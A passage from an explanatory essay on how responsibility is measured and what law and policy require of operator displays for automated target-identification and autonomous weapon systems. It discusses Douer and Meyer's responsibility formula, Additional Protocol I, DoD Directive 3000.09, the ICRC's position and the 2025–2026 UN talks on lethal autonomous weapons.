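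The result depends on the operator having separate information. In the general version of the formula, Y includes every reading the machine took and its conclusion. An operator who sees only those readings, and always responds to the same readings in the same way, has a share of zero. Showing the cues behind a label therefore may not raise the operator's share, although it may still prevent a mistaken shot. In the Army's 1985 experiment, people did better than the computer because they had a cue it lacked. On a ship, such a cue might be an answer over the radio or a report that the enemy is copying civil codes. The display could mark such items "not included in the assessment", so the operator knows where their judgement can add something.

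### What the measure leaves out

A zero share of responsibility is harsh for an operator who looks at the machine's own readings and correctly overrules its label. The general formula counts information that only the person supplied and ignores skill in weighing information that both have. It would also give 100 per cent to an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin. An operator who examines every case and agrees with a nearly perfect machine gets about the same share as one who never looks.

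A larger share is therefore not always better, as Douer and Meyer's own experiment shows. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), 60 students judged whether rectangles came from a long or a short group, with help from an imperfect aid. The experimenters controlled how hard the task was for each student and how accurate the aid was.

| Best accuracy without the aid | Accuracy of the aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
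| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |

The model predicted three of the four shares fairly well. In the first row, students with poor information of their own relied too little on a good aid and took a much larger share than they should have. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by copying the aid every time (roughly 87 per cent correct instead of 84). A navy that tried to maximise its operators' share could easily lead them to rely too little on a good aid when deciding whether to fire missiles.

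The formula also ignores time, so it gives the same share to a decision made in 20 seconds as to one made in ten minutes if the resulting choices are the same. It assumes that the person and the machine perform steadily, with no learning or fatigue. It also leaves out earlier choices, so a captain who chooses to switch a weapon to automatic has no share in the individual launches that follow.

An average over many decisions is also of little use to an inquiry into a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes separate measures for single decisions of how much the person contributed to the estimate and how reasonable the action was. In its example, an object is 72 per cent likely to be what the machine is looking for given the machine's report alone, 1 per cent likely given the person's own observation alone, and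 8 per cent likely given both. The person rejects the object and turns out to be wrong. By these measures, the person's contribution to the estimate was 79 per cent, and the decision was entirely reasonable because rejecting had a much better expected outcome.

An inquiry could separate contribution from fault in this way only if it knew what the operator had seen. The investigators of Flight 655 could not determine from the tapes what the captain's display had shown, so a navy that wants to judge its operators fairly should record their screens.

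### The duty to verify

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, sets out the main rules for choosing targets on land. Three of its articles affect what a display should show:

- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.
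- Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.
- Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether one is in military use, they must presume that it is not.

The presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 apply only when someone is in doubt. A filter that merges conflicting evidence into the label "military facility" hides the reasons for doubt, so the presumption that should have protected a school may never apply. The duty to verify is stronger because it applies even when no one is in doubt. At Minab, nothing in the record raised doubt about the building, but checking it against a recent image could have.

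How much checking is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This rule is sensible, but it was easier to apply when information was kept on paper. Lawyers could disagree about whether "reasonably available" covers an analyst's note in an unconnected database or an item that a filter hides two menus down, and the protocol doesn't settle the question.

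The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, although many of its rules bind them as customary law. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to say that commanders must presume people and objects to be civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. The protocol's detailed articles largely do not cover a warship firing at an aircraft over the sea. The protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions" there, which is even less specific about displays.

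### What the Pentagon and the Red Cross ask for

The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, reissued January 2023), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials avoided the word "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. An American delegation told the UN talks that an operator who is "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" may control every part of a weapon while exercising little judgement.

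The directive covers displays in more detail than the protocol does. An interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The feedback requirement is close to Hew's condition that commanders can check their sensors. It would plausibly cover a failing IFF set or a range gate left pointing at an airport, though the directive mentions neither. The 2023 version added the department's ethical principles for AI, under which the relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

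These rules cover weapon systems that find and rank targets for an operator to choose from, so they apply to a warship's combat system. It is less clear whether they apply to planning software such as Maven, which is not part of any one weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives more general advice on decision-support software in its 2019 position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. It calls for a "human-centred approach", in which software helps people make the judgements that the law requires but doesn't replace them. It accepts that better information could help commanders protect civilians, but warns against relying too heavily on a machine's output. Designers can learn from the paper that operators need time and understanding, but not how many seconds they need or which items they must see.

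The ICRC is stricter about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Predictability matters because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, when or where. No display can fully make up for that, because it cannot show a target the weapon has not yet chosen.

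### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980. Most of the drafting took place in a group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, contains several passages that matter for displays:

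- "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law.
- States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", along with training in what the autonomous functions can and can't do.
- They should prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible.
- Responsibility remains with states and people, because nobody can transfer it to a machine.

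The draft defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. This definition excludes a ship whose captain authorises each launch and targeting software that leaves the decision to an officer. It probably includes an Aegis ship in a fully automatic mode. The demand for an understandable interface therefore applies to the weapons that leave the operator least to do, but not to the many systems in which a person decides whether to fire based on filtered information on a screen.

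According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states took part in the agreement. In another UN transcript, Türkiye said that, in its view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

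On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, that the United States and Russia opposed one, and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". So as of late 2026, no treaty specifically covers what the operator of an autonomous weapon must be able to see.

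### Flexible or too vague to test

All these texts call for understanding or verification in context, and none lists what a display should show. Arguably, they are right not to. A treaty drafted after Flight 655 might have required an altitude trend on every screen, including those where it would mislead the crew, and governments would have needed years to amend it. Because the 1977 protocol says "verify" without specifying how, it still applies to software its drafters could not have imagined.

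The other reading is that nobody could fail such a standard. The IFF panel on *Vincennes* was understandable in any ordinary sense, even though the code it showed came from the wrong aircraft. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" is just as understandable when the building has become a school.

Campaigners have mostly objected that the provisions are too weak in law. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, asked for one group of measures to become legal requirements. In the December draft, that group included testing, training and reducing automation bias. Legal requirements would give states a stronger reason to act, but making the duty to provide an "understandable" interface binding would not make it easier to test.

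The first reading seems right about lists and the second about tests, and a standard could satisfy both. The law could remain general while requiring each armed force to set measurable criteria for each setting in which it uses a filter. For air defence near an airway, for example, a navy might require 19 of 20 trained crews to notice within 30 seconds that an IFF reply has come from a different aircraft. Designers could meet this criterion with a warning, a line on the map or a better panel, because it doesn't prescribe any particular item. It also tests what the operator understands, which a list can't do.

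Such criteria would fit naturally in the December draft, which calls for states to review the legality of these weapons, and to review them again after any modification that significantly affects how they identify and select targets. If the same duty covered filters, a navy that retrained one or changed its ranking would have to run the crew tests again. States would probably keep the results secret, with some justification, so outsiders would have to trust the reviewers or appoint auditors with access. Someone would still have to decide whether it is enough for 19 crews in 20 to pass, since a crew that fails may shoot down an airliner.
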